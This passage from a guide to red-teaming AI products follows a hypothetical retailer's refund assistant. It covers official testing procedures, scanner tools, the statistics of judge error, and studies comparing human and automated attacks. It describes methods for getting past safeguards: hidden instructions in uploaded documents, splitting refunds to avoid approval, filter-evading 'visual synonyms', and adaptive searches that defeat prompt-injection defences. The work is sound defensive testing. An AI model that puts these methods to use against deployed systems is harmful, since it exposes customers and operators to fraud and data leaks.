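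The Japan AI Safety Institute calls for two reports after a red teaming exercise. The testers write the first, which covers the test conditions, the scenarios, the exact inputs and responses in successful attacks, why those attacks count as successes, and possible remedies. It also lists high-risk scenarios that the team chose not to run. The product's manager uses the testers' report to write a final one, which adds the effect on the business and proposes a direction for repairs. The manager is well placed to estimate costs but has a reason to play down faults in their own product. Attaching the testers' report unedited would let senior management compare the two.

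The institute recommends following repairs by checking settings, reviewing documents or repeating the attacks "if necessary". Repeating the attacks should be standard for faults in a model's behaviour, because a new line in the standing instructions may be in place and still not work. But in the institute's procedure, the red team dissolves once management approves the improvement plan, before anyone has made the repairs. The retailer should therefore include retest days in the original contract.

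### What OWASP's 2026 manual changes

OWASP has since published a more practical *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*. The 2025 guide offers lists of techniques and groups them by the part of the system under test: the model, its implementation, the wider system and its use by people. The manual follows the course of an attack instead. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to it, describes eight phases:

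1. planning and scoping
2. reconnaissance and fingerprinting
3. surface mapping
4. exploitation
5. persistence and escalation
6. post-exploitation and impact
7. evaluation and reporting
8. post-engagement and remediation

Planning, scope and rules of engagement remain much as they were. The clearest additions come before and after the attack. In the reconnaissance phase, testers work out what kind of system they are attacking, for instance by inferring the model's family from how it refuses requests. In the persistence phase, they check whether an attack outlasts the conversation it began in, perhaps by corrupting an agent's memory. If the retailer's assistant remembers customers between visits, an instruction hidden in a document on Monday could still affect a refund on Friday. Testers who start a fresh conversation each time would never see this effect.

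The last phase pairs each confirmed attack with a way to detect it in future and adds the attack to the build pipeline as a regression test. The manual was open for public comment in July 2026, so details may change. NeuralTrust has an interest in promoting it, since the manual's appendix features one of the company's own attack techniques. An organisation that already follows the Japanese procedure could, without starting again, add the persistence checks to its attack scenarios and the detection rules to its reports.

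### How OpenAI uses outside testers

OpenAI has used external red teamers for its major models since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) is the company's own account of the method.

OpenAI's staff choose the first areas to test because they have seen the early evaluation results. Ideally, each area comes with a question about who might harm whom, and how. The company then looks for people who can answer it. For GPT-4, it prioritized natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously and seek power. For DALL-E 3, the main concerns were misleading images and bias. The company considers profession, age, gender, education, location and language when selecting testers. They may be individual specialists, academic groups or commercial firms, and they can add areas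 once they start.

OpenAI chooses which version of a model to give testers based on what it wants to learn. Testing a model without safety measures reveals its basic capabilities, but the model is harder to use, and the findings may be out of date by release. Testing versions with some or all of the safety measures shows which risks remain. Only the released product also includes protections such as action against abusive accounts, but by then the public has access too.

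Ahmad and colleagues describe three kinds of interface for testers. An API lets them run many prompts with a script. The consumer product shows what ordinary users would experience. A purpose-built feedback platform can display several responses to the same prompt side by side, which helps when outputs vary. Testers also receive a description of the model and its existing safeguards, the priority areas, and a format for their findings. A typical record contains the prompt and output, the type and level of risk, and the reason for that level.

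OpenAI gives testers open-ended instructions when it wants to discover new risks and more structured ones when it wants to test known risks. During testing of GPT-4o's speech feature, the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, which few planners would have thought to tell testers to look for. During DALL-E testing, people got around the filter for sexual images by using "visual synonyms", which are descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the filter before release.

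After a campaign, staff check each example against existing policy and decide whether they need a new policy. Some prompts become the starting point for automated tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate more prompts from the ones testers had written.

Ahmad and colleagues admit several limits. Findings go out of date as the product changes, and the method takes more time and money than many organisations have. Testers can suffer psychological harm from the material, and a newly discovered jailbreak can help attackers if it leaks. People with early access may gain an advantage in research or business. As models become more capable, fewer people will know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous. The paper is also a company's account of its own practice and does not compare the results with those of cheaper methods. For a retailer with one assistant, the parts worth copying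 are matching people to questions and using a fixed format for findings.

### A two-week exercise at the retailer

The figures in this example are invented to show the scale of the work. The retailer plans to launch its refund tool in two months. It hires two testers for ten working days and adds four of its own staff part-time: a developer, a customer-service employee, a fraud specialist and the product manager. The contract and test accounts are ready before the first day.

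| Work | Working days | Hired testers, person-days | Retailer's staff, person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model and scenarios | 1–2 | 4 | 4 |
| Attack sessions | 3–7 | 10 | 4 |
| Reruns and severity rating | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Report and review | 9–10 | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **20** | **10** |

The group proposes 18 attack scenarios and has time for 12. The report lists the other six as untested. The two testers each make 40 attempts a day for five days, and the customer-service employee makes 40 a day for two days. That is 480 attempts in total, an average of 40 per scenario. Each attempt takes roughly ten minutes, including notes.

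Thirty-one of these attempts succeed. The attack success rate of about 6% is a poor measure of the assistant's overall security, because testers kept trying only the attacks that looked promising. Many of the successes share a cause, so they amount to seven findings. On day 8 the testers test each finding 20 times under fixed conditions.

| Finding | Successes in 20 reruns | Severity |
|---|---|---|
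| Any customer's order can be looked up by its number | 20 | Critical |
| Hidden text in an uploaded document sends an order history to a stranger | 6 | Critical |
| A customer avoids human approval by splitting a large refund into small ones | 9 | High |
| A planted review puts a phishing link into a product summary | 4 | High |
| The assistant promises a longer returns period when asked in Polish | 11 | Medium |
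| The assistant reveals its standing instructions | 15 | Low |
| The assistant insults a rival shop after a long conversation | 2 | Low |

The fraud specialist suggested splitting the refund, and the customer-service employee noticed the false promise in Polish. The testers reported the permissions fault in the order lookup on the day they found it.

Three weeks later, one tester returns for two days, which brings the total to 32 person-days. Six of the attacks now fail. The split refund still works if the customer spreads the requests over two conversations, because the developers' fix only counts refunds within a single conversation. Replaying the original attack word for word would not have revealed this gap.

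The insults may only appear to be fixed. They appeared in 2 of 20 reruns, and if the true rate is still 10%, there is about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of seeing none in another 20. The tester would need 29 clean runs to bring that below 5%. The retailer might accept this uncertainty for a low-severity finding, but it should do the extra runs if the attack leaked customer data.

### How exercises go wrong

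The most predictable problem is that results go out of date. If the retailer's model provider replaces the model a month after the exercise, some of the seven faults may disappear, and attacks that failed in all 40 attempts may start to work. Old clean results are probably more dangerous than old findings, because nobody has a reason to repeat a test that found no fault. The first page of the report should list the exact versions of the model and standing instructions, and the changes that would require a new test.

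Exercises can also leave out the riskiest parts of a system, sometimes simply because nobody connected the email tool to the test copy or the payment system's owner never gave permission. Managers worried about a launch date may also prefer a narrow test. The Japan AI Safety Institute wants the product's manager to help set the scope while the testers stay independent, a balance that can be hard to keep. Some exclusions are legitimate, as when a commercial provider does not disclose its training data. Giving a reason for each exclusion helps, as does having a senior manager outside the product team sign for the untested risk, because a manager who has to sign may well allow more time for testing.

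A 60-page report that does not rank its findings gives a busy manager little to decide on and may go unread. OWASP advises building scenarios around outcomes that matter to the people responsible for the risk, and "customers can read each other's orders" will get more attention than the name of an attack technique. The retailer should also schedule the meeting to decide on repairs before the exercise begins, while the people who control the budget are still available. The Japanese guide calls for strict control of the report because it would help an attacker, but if only the security department can read it, the developers who have to fix the refund tool will not know what is wrong with it. They need at least the full entries for the parts they maintain, including the inputs that worked.

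## Automated scans in the build pipeline

A manual exercise tests one version of a product. If the retailer's developers rewrite the assistant's instructions a week later, nobody will bring back two hired testers. A scanner can repeat the routine part of their work after every change. Installing one is quick, but getting results reliable enough to use in deciding whether a release goes ahead takes much longer, mainly because scanners misjudge many replies and small differences between percentages often mean nothing.

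### The parts of a scanner

Most scanners pass each attack through the same sequence, which Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, trace through several open-source tools. It has five parts:

- The **attack source** supplies hostile inputs. It may be a fixed file of prompts, a program that rewords or encodes them, or a language model that writes new ones.
- The **sender** delivers each input and records the reply. In longer attacks it also keeps the conversation going.
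- The **target** is the system under attack, either a bare model or the whole product.
- The **automated judge** labels each reply as a success or a failure for the attacker.
- The **report** adds up the labels, usually as an attack success rate for each category of attack.

The attack success rate over *N* attempts is (1/*N*) Σ *E*(*xᵢ*, *M(xᵢ)*), where *xᵢ* is an attack, *M(xᵢ)* is the target's reply and *E* is a judge that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Replacing the judge can change the rate even when the product has stayed the same.

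Some judges follow fixed rules, such as searching a reply for "I can't help with that". They are cheap to run and consistent, but they miss refusals phrased in unexpected words. Other judges are language models that assess the reply against written criteria. For attacks on tools, the retailer's logs are more reliable than either kind of judge, and OWASP's *AI security testing* also recommends checking the software that carries out an action.

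### garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo

Three widely used scanners are free and open source, and each now belongs to a large AI company.

NVIDIA's garak is the closest to a ready-made scanner. It includes a large collection of attacks, called probes, and detectors for assessing the replies. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the probes cover weaknesses from data leakage to jailbreaks, and some adapt to the target. The tool produces a full log, a summary page and a separate list of successful attacks. AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools, reports that version 0.14.0, released in February 2026, added a settings format that build pipelines can generate more easily. NVIDIA and outside contributors still update the software.

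PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, comes from Microsoft's AI Red Team. It is more of a construction kit, and its strength is attacks that unfold over several messages and change with each reply. Microsoft's *PyRIT* lists a command-line scanner, a graphical interface and a programming framework. The tool can also operate a web browser, so it can test the chat window customers use. The project has changed quickly. Version 1.0.0 came out on 24 July 2026 and 1.1.0 on 4 September, according to *PyRIT Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, and Microsoft has since published 1.2.1. Rubinlake warns that scripts and stored results from before version 1.0 need converting, and that choosing goals and judges takes security expertise. Companies that would rather not run PyRIT themselves can use a hosted service built on it, which was in public preview last November (Microsoft, 2025).

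Promptfoo suits developers who want security tests alongside their ordinary quality tests. They describe the application and the tests in a settings file, and the pipeline runs the tests. The tool can also compare models from different providers. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would buy the company and build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents. Promptfoo now describes itself as part of OpenAI and remains open source. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep supporting many providers and reported 130,000 monthly active developers.

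The sale creates a possible conflict of interest, since Promptfoo's users may be comparing OpenAI's models with a competitor's. Nothing published so far suggests that the results favour OpenAI, and outsiders can inspect the code. A company making an expensive choice between providers could still repeat the comparison with garak. For the retailer's weekly releases, Promptfoo or garak would be easier to start with, and PyRIT would be worth adding once someone has time to design longer attacks.

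### From expert probing to thousands of prompts

A scanner's built-in attacks are general, but the retailer's worst findings came from people who knew its business. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) gives an early account of how to turn that knowledge into automated tests. Experts first write a clear description of a threat and probe the model ad hoc. As they learn which inputs work, they standardize them. A language model then generates hundreds or thousands of variants, so the tests cover more cases in a fraction of the time.

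By June 2024 Anthropic had used this method to test for national security risks and election integrity, consulting the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, on the latter. Anthropic explained the method but gave little evidence of how well it works, with no figures for how many variants worked or how many its staff had to discard.

The retailer could do the same with its fraud specialist's split refund. A tester can turn it into a template with blanks for the amount, the number of requests and the customer's excuse, and a model can fill in 500 versions, some in Polish. Someone should read a sample before adding them to the scan, because generated attacks tend to drift from the original. A version that politely asks about the refund policy will always fail as an attack and make the assistant look safer than it is.

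The 500 versions are also all variations on one idea, so they test the refund limit thoroughly but would never reveal that a customer can look up other people's orders.

### Setting up the scan

OWASP suggests starting with a public collection of attacks and removing those whose success the organisation would accept. The retailer may not care if someone gets its assistant to write a poem about cheese. Staff should keep the rejected attacks in case the assistant later moves to a setting where they matter. They then add attacks made for the product, each with a way to detect success. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) similarly point out in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that a bank chatbot's attack success rate may mislead if the attacks have nothing to do with banking. They propose separate rates for attacks that fit the application and those that don't.

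The attacks should take the same route as real inputs. OWASP recommends sending them through the product's own interface, with its filters switched on, and placing hidden instructions in documents that go through the real upload process. If the assistant searches a document store, the scan should first confirm that the search returns the planted document. Otherwise, a harmless reply might only mean that the attack never reached the model.

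Permission tests don't need the model. OWASP advises sending forged requests straight to the software that controls access. For the retailer, a script could sign in as one customer and request another customer's order. The result should be the same every time, so this is an ordinary software test that costs almost nothing to run and gives a clear pass or fail.

A workable timetable for the retailer might look like this:

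| When | What runs | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Every change | Permission tests, and 30 stored attacks tried 5 to 14 times each | 150 to 420 |
| Every night | The full set of 10,000 prompts, once each | 10,000 |
| Before a release | The full set, five times each | 50,000 |

The number of tries for a stored attack should depend on how often it originally worked. The hidden text that leaked an order history succeeded in 6 of 20 reruns. If a change brings that fault back at the same 30% rate, five tries will miss it about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and nine tries will miss it about 4% of the time. The planted review worked in only 4 of 20 reruns, so it needs 14 tries for a similarly low miss rate.

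Two scans are comparable only if nothing but the product changes between them. The team therefore has to fix and record the versions of the scanner, the attack set, the judge and the judge's instructions. It also has to record the versions of the assistant's model, instructions and tools, which should match those in live use. If a model writes new attacks each night, the results are hard to compare, because a higher success rate may only mean that the model wrote better attacks. The team can save one generated set for comparisons and use new attacks to look for new faults.

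The baseline is the result for the version that customers already use. One scan isn't enough to establish it, because results vary between runs, as Srivastava and colleagues point out. Three to five runs on different nights would show the team roughly how much each category's results normally vary.

Published attack success rates for other products make poor baselines. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* explains that researchers' choices about which prompts to test and what counts as an attempt or a success can move the rate by 50 percentage points or more. In *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that such comparisons often don't support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer or which attack is stronger.

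garak offers a partial remedy by grading results against a reference set of other models. NVIDIA chooses recent models of several sizes, with no more than two from any provider. This can help when the retailer is choosing a model. It helps less with releases, because the grade can change when NVIDIA updates the reference set, and most of those models have no refund tool.

### How many attempts are enough

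If the scan sends 300 attacks and none succeeds, the team can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance *p* of success. The probability of no successes is then (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. After *n* attempts with no successes, the upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts.

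Even a 1% success rate gives an attacker about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a fraudster with a script can make 100 attempts quickly.

For this reason garak also reports hit@k, the chance that at least one of *k* tries at the same prompt succeeds, averaged over all prompts. If a prompt succeeded in *c* of *n* tries, the estimate for that prompt is 1 − C(*n*−*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tries from *n*. NVIDIA's *Reporting* gives an example with five prompts, each of which succeeds in one of five tries. The ordinary attack success rate is 20%, but hit@5 is 100%, because every prompt succeeds at least once in five tries.

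The weakest assumption in all these calculations is that attempts succeed or fail independently. If 1% of the prompts in a set always work and the rest never do, the average success rate is still 1%, but an attacker who picks one prompt at random and repeats it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, not 63%. An attacker who tries 100 different prompts from the set has roughly a 63% chance. The team can distinguish this set from one where every prompt works 1% of the time only if it tries each prompt several times and keeps each prompt's results separate.

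Generated variants raise the same difficulty, since a defence that stops one wording of the split refund will probably stop many others. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variants of each idea and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. For 3,000 prompts made from 100 ideas with 30 wordings each, an invented but plausible correlation of 0.3 gives a divisor of 9.7, so the prompts carry about as much information as 309 independent ones. A clean result then supports an upper limit nearer 1% than 0.1%. New ideas would improve the scan more than new wordings.

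Comparing two versions of an assistant takes more attempts than people usually expect. Suppose the old version fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts and the new one on 30 of 1,000, a rise from 2% to 3%. The combined rate is 2.5%, which gives the difference a standard error of √(0.025 × 0.975 × 2/1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. Dividing the one-point rise by this gives *z* ≈ 1.4, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. With no real change, a difference at least this large would appear about 15% of the time.

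The team needs about 3,800 independent prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 2% to 3%. The calculation is (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97)/0.01², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The retailer's nightly set of 10,000 exceeds this number, but may still be too small if most of the prompts are variants of a few dozen ideas and so not independent.

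Comparing results prompt by prompt can reveal more than comparing totals. If the same 20 prompts fail in both versions and ten others fail only in the new one, chance is an unlikely explanation, because all ten changes would be for the worse only about 0.1% of the time if either direction were equally likely. If 15 old failures disappeared and 25 new ones appeared, the totals would still be 20 and 30, but chance could easily explain the difference. A useful report should therefore list the prompts whose results changed.

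### What the judge gets wrong

These calculations all assume that the judge's labels are correct. Two rates measure the judge's accuracy. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of successful attacks that the judge flags. The false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it flags by mistake.

Suppose 2% of the retailer's 10,000 nightly attacks really succeed, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

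| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack succeeded** | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| **Attack failed** | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| **Total** | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The scan reports an attack success rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true figure, and 490 of its 670 flags (73%) are false. The judge isn't especially inaccurate, but failed attacks outnumber successful ones 49 to 1, so misjudging even a small share of the failures produces more false flags than there are real successes.

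If the team knows both error rates, it can correct the total by subtracting the false-positive rate from the reported rate and dividing by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. Here that is (6.7% − 5%)/(90% − 5%), or 2%. But even a small change in the judge's false-positive rate would make the corrected figure misleading. If that rate rose from 5% to 6%, the scan would show 7.7%, although the assistant hadn't changed. A real rise in successful attacks from 2% to 3% would produce nearly the same total, 7.6%. The team couldn't tell the two apart from the totals, so it must pin the judge as strictly as the product. The false flags also add noise, so detecting the rise from 2% to 3% with this judge would take about 14,000 prompts per version instead of 3,800.

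Measured error rates are often worse than those in the example. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) describes how Microsoft's AI Red Team checked the judges in PyRIT. The judges had flagged off-topic replies and replies that only sounded dangerous, and had missed harmful content that came with disclaimers and polite language. To measure how often this happened, the team spent months collecting hundreds of prompts and replies for people to grade.

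Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* compares ten judge configurations against human grades. The most accurate one agreed with people 83% of the time. It counts any reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, so it caught 96% of the real successes, but only 76% of its flags were correct. Another configuration, which asks a model directly whether the attacker achieved the goal, caught only 70% of the successes, but 89% of its flags were correct.

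About half the replies in Microsoft's test set were successful attacks, which implies false-positive rates of roughly 28% and 8% for the two judges. In a scan where only 2% of attacks succeed, about 94% of the first judge's flags and 85% of the second's would be false. These shares may well be lower in practice, since a routine scan produces many plain refusals that are easy to judge, and both judges rely on GPT-4o, a fairly old model. Accuracy also varies by subject. On a severity scale from 0 to 1, a GPT-4o judge was off by an average of 0.16 for violence and 0.34 for software exploits.

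Erez and colleagues at Fujitsu measured how much the choice of judge matters in garak. They ran 25 of its attack categories against three models, which gave about 23,000 prompts and replies. Garak's own detectors and a general-purpose judge based on Grok 4.1 then labeled the same replies. The two disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. In the Misleading category, they disagreed on 97%. Random labeling would produce disagreement about half the time, so the two probably used different criteria for success in that category.

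Because disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is wrong, Erez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check the replies step by step without seeing the earlier labels, and compared a sample of its decisions with human ones. Replacing the detectors in unstable categories raised accuracy, measured against GPT-5.2's decisions, from 72% to 89%. The improvement could be smaller in practice, since GPT-5.2 may share some mistakes with the judge that scored better against it. They also estimate that reported rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction, depending on the judge. The tests used garak 0.13.2, and NVIDIA has changed the tool since.

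NVIDIA's *Detector Quality Metrics* now publishes error rates for some detectors, based on human and model labels. Where these exist, garak widens its confidence intervals, the ranges likely to contain the true rate, to allow for the detector's mistakes. Where they don't, it treats the detector as perfect, so the interval is narrower than it should be. NVIDIA rates a detector as excellent if its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and the share of flags that are correct, exceeds 0.8. However, a high F1 on a balanced test set doesn't guarantee useful results in a scan where successes are rare. Microsoft's most accurate judge, with an F1 of 0.85, would be rated excellent but would probably raise many false flags in such a scan.

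The retailer should test its judge on its own replies, combining known successes from earlier exercises with a random sample of replies that people have confirmed as harmless. Picking all the replies at random won't work well because missed successes are rare. In the example, the 9,330 replies that the judge passed contain only 20, so a sample of 200 would probably contain none. The retailer needs to measure the judge again after changing its model, temperature setting or criteria, and PyRIT stores the accuracy of each such configuration separately.

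Judge errors can also cut an attack short. In PyRIT's multi-turn attacks, a "true" label ends the conversation, so if the judge wrongly reports success on the third message, the scan never sends a fourth that might have worked.

### What a scan costs

In September 2026 Anthropic charged $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for its model Claude Opus 5.5. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes. If the retailer's assistant runs on that model, a release scan that tries 10,000 prompts five times each costs $600, not counting the cost of judging the replies. This assumes 500 tokens in each prompt and 500 in each reply, so the scan uses 25 million input tokens, which cost $100, and 25 million output tokens, which cost $500.

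A judge model at the same price would add $400 if it reads 1,500 tokens per attempt (the attack, the reply and the judging criteria) and writes 100. The assistant's standing instructions and tool descriptions also count as input on every attempt. If they total 3,000 tokens, they add another $600 unless the provider discounts repeated text.

Long conversations cost far more because the sender normally resubmits the whole conversation with each new message. If each message is 500 tokens, a ten-turn conversation uses 50,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens. Excluding the model that writes the attacks, that costs $0.30, or 25 times the $0.012 for a single exchange. The retailer might therefore reserve long attacks for the refund and email tools. The 150 to 420 short conversations after each change would cost about $2 to $5, excluding the cost of judging them.

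People's time is likely to be the largest expense. At one minute per flag, the 670 flags from a single night would take about 11 hours to read. A second judge with the same error rates and independent mistakes would reduce them to about 187, 162 of them real, but would raise the number of missed successes from 20 to 38. The actual benefit would be smaller because two language models will often misread the same reply. Grouping flags by attack idea costs nothing and may help just as much, since one fault can produce 50 flags.

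### When a scan should block a release

A pipeline can stop a release automatically when a test fails. Rubinlake advises against letting PyRIT do this while its scores vary between runs, and recommends nightly or pre-release scans whose findings a security engineer reviews. This is sound advice for any test scored by a language model, if the model is as inaccurate as the judges Microsoft measured. If false alarms keep stopping releases, developers will soon become frustrated enough to turn the test off.

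Results that do not depend on such a judge can block a release by themselves. For the retailer, these would be a failed permission test or the return of a critical or high-severity fault confirmed in the logs, such as an email sent to an outside address. One occurrence is enough, even if the attack failed on the other 13 tries.

Other flags should go to a named person who reads the conversation and decides whether the attack worked. If that person confirms a new critical finding, the release waits, whatever the overall rate. A rule based only on the average would be dangerous because an assistant that emails order histories to strangers in 1% of attempts would meet the 5% target in *Continuous Red Teaming*. OWASP also warns against dismissing severe outcomes because they seldom appear in tests. According to NVIDIA's *Evaluators*, garak has settings for both a threshold and zero tolerance,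 and the retailer could use zero tolerance for its refund and email tools.

When the rate for a whole category rises, the team should run a second scan before delaying a release. If the team checks 25 categories a night at the usual 5% significance level, it has a 72% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the categories are independent. Requiring the same category to exceed the limit again in a fresh scan reduces that chance to about 6%.

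The rule also has to cover failed scans. An assistant that returns an error message to every prompt has an attack success rate of zero. garak separately counts the replies it cannot score, and the team should treat a scan with many of them as incomplete and hold the release until a proper scan has finished.

The reviewer needs regular hours for this work and the authority to hold a release. A manager can overrule the reviewer but should sign a note giving the reason. The reviewer should save each decision with the reply it concerns. After a few months the retailer will have several hundred labelled replies from its own product, enough to measure its judge's accuracy properly and perhaps to let more of the tests block releases automatically.

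## What people and automated attacks each find

If the retailer's nightly scan finds nothing for a month, the team knows that the assistant resists the scanner's set of attacks, sent the way the scanner sends them. Real attackers can try other attacks, and they can change an attack after watching it fail. Whether the retailer still needs human testers depends on how much a person, or a more adaptable program, would find that the scan missed. Several studies since 2025 have compared people with software on the same targets. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they measure success differently.

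### Puzzles on the Crucible platform

The security company Dreadnode runs Crucible, a free website of puzzles in which users attack protected AI systems to obtain a secret string called a flag. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of these puzzles over 400 days. Users who sent at least some of their attacks by script solved the puzzles 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

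These percentages count pairs of one user and one puzzle. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. Users ran scripts in 347 pairs. They succeeded in 76.9% of the 160 pairs where they used scripts alone, and in 63.1% of the 187 pairs where they mixed scripts with manual work. Mulla and colleagues still recommend mixing the two. Their figures don't support this, but they may be right, since people probably switched methods when they found a puzzle hard.

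Crucible's logs do not record whether a person or a script sent a message, so the researchers had to infer which it was. They labelled a session automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and manual if it had ten or fewer. For less obvious sessions they used a statistical classifier and two language models. Because these labels depend partly on the number of requests, some of the 22-point gap reflects how long people kept trying. Someone who gave up after three prompts counts as a manual failure, and the average manual session had 8 attempts, compared with 472.5 for the average automated session.

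Users also chose their own method, and someone who can write an attack script is probably more skilled and determined than the typical visitor, who made 18 attempts in total. But people tend to automate the harder puzzles, which should lower the automated success rate. Automation had the higher rate on 25 of the 30 puzzles, so a different mix of puzzles is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The figures for single puzzles are weak, though. An automated rate of 75% on one of them seems to be based on about four users.

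Mulla and colleagues also report that successful manual attacks were typically 5.2 times faster than automated ones. The timing data are hard to trust, because the text gives a manual solving time of 167 minutes for a puzzle that, according to the paper's table, nobody solved manually. Two sessions better illustrate how the methods differ. In one, a script sent 613 failed variations on a database query before the 614th exposed a hidden table. In the other, a person obtained a flag with 12 messages by presenting the request as a game.

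Every Crucible puzzle has a flag, and the site confirms at once when a user has found it. This makes the puzzles convenient for testing software, and *AIRTBench* (2025) later used 70 of them to test AI agents. But nobody tells the retailer's testers that splitting a refund is worth trying, or confirms that a wrong promise about returns in Polish counts as a failure. The Crucible study is fair evidence that scripts help people reach a goal they have been given, but it can't show who chooses better goals. Dreadnode also has an interest in the answer, since its later paper, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), promotes the company's own automated system as a way to cut the work from weeks to hours.

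### Why a defence can pass a fixed list and still fail

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically against a fixed set of known attacks or a general-purpose attack program not adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, and the success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12.

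One of their methods is an automated search. A language model proposes several hostile texts, and the program tries each one on the defended system. A second model scores from 1 to 10 how close each text came to its goal. The program keeps the most promising texts and asks the first model to improve them, for up to 800 tries per scenario. The scenarios came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent reads emails, files and messages that may contain planted instructions. The results for one model, GPT-5 Mini, show how little the benchmark's own fixed attack revealed:

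| Defence added to GPT-5 Mini | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 0% | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI (detector) | 0% | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 0% | 75% | 45 |
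| Model Armor (detector) | 0% | 56% | 76 |
| MELON (compares two runs of the model) | 0% | 71% | 110 |

The medians cover only scenarios where the search succeeded. Nasr and colleagues left out some tasks when testing Protect AI's detector, so its 81% does not mean the detector made matters worse.

The fixed attack, a single well-known template, failed every time, even with no defence in place. A team that ran only this test would have concluded that GPT-5 Mini was secure, and could not have told which defences helped. Spotlighting and PIGuard appeared to help, as each brought the adaptive attack's success rate below 50%, but PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 72% to 54%. The retailer's 10,000 prompts would be a harder test than the template, but they too were written before anyone saw how the current defence responds.

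The defences failed for different reasons. Developers train detectors on known attacks, so a harmful request worded like ordinary office procedure can pass. Defences that remind the model of the user's task do little when the attacker presents the harmful action as part of that task. MELON partly relies on the attacker not knowing how it works. On one model, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it. A customer with no technical skill can adapt in the same way, by asking for several small refunds after noticing that the shop's assistant blocks large ones.

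Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In every challenge, at least one participant succeeded. On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, people collectively had a success rate of 100%, compared with 69% for the search.

The comparison favored the humans, because their score counts a scenario as broken if anyone broke it, while the search had one run at each. If 100 people independently attack a scenario and each has a 5% chance of success, at least one will succeed about 99% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would have improved the search considerably, because its results varied a lot. The individual scores are more relevant to the retailer, which can afford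 two testers but not 500. Judging by those scores, an average tester may find less than a good program.

### Public competitions against AI agents

Larger contests have tested agents that can act through tools, as the retailer's assistant does. The security company Gray Swan held one in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK government's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes and made about 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated scenarios. More than 62,000 succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour.

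That is about 3.4% of attempts. The paper's overall rate is 12.7% because it divides successes by sessions, and one session can contain many attempts. By that measure, the rate was 27.1% for instructions hidden in outside material and 5.7% for direct messages to the agent. If this pattern holds for the retailer, its product reviews and uploaded documents deserve more testing than its chat window.

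The organisers then kept 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them against 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. Most models broke nearly all the rules within ten tries per behaviour. A fixed list of attacks can therefore be a demanding test while it is new, especially if skilled people wrote it for similar systems.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up competition in late 2025, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. The competitors succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept rising in step with attempts until the end, so the competitors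 showed no sign of running out of attacks.

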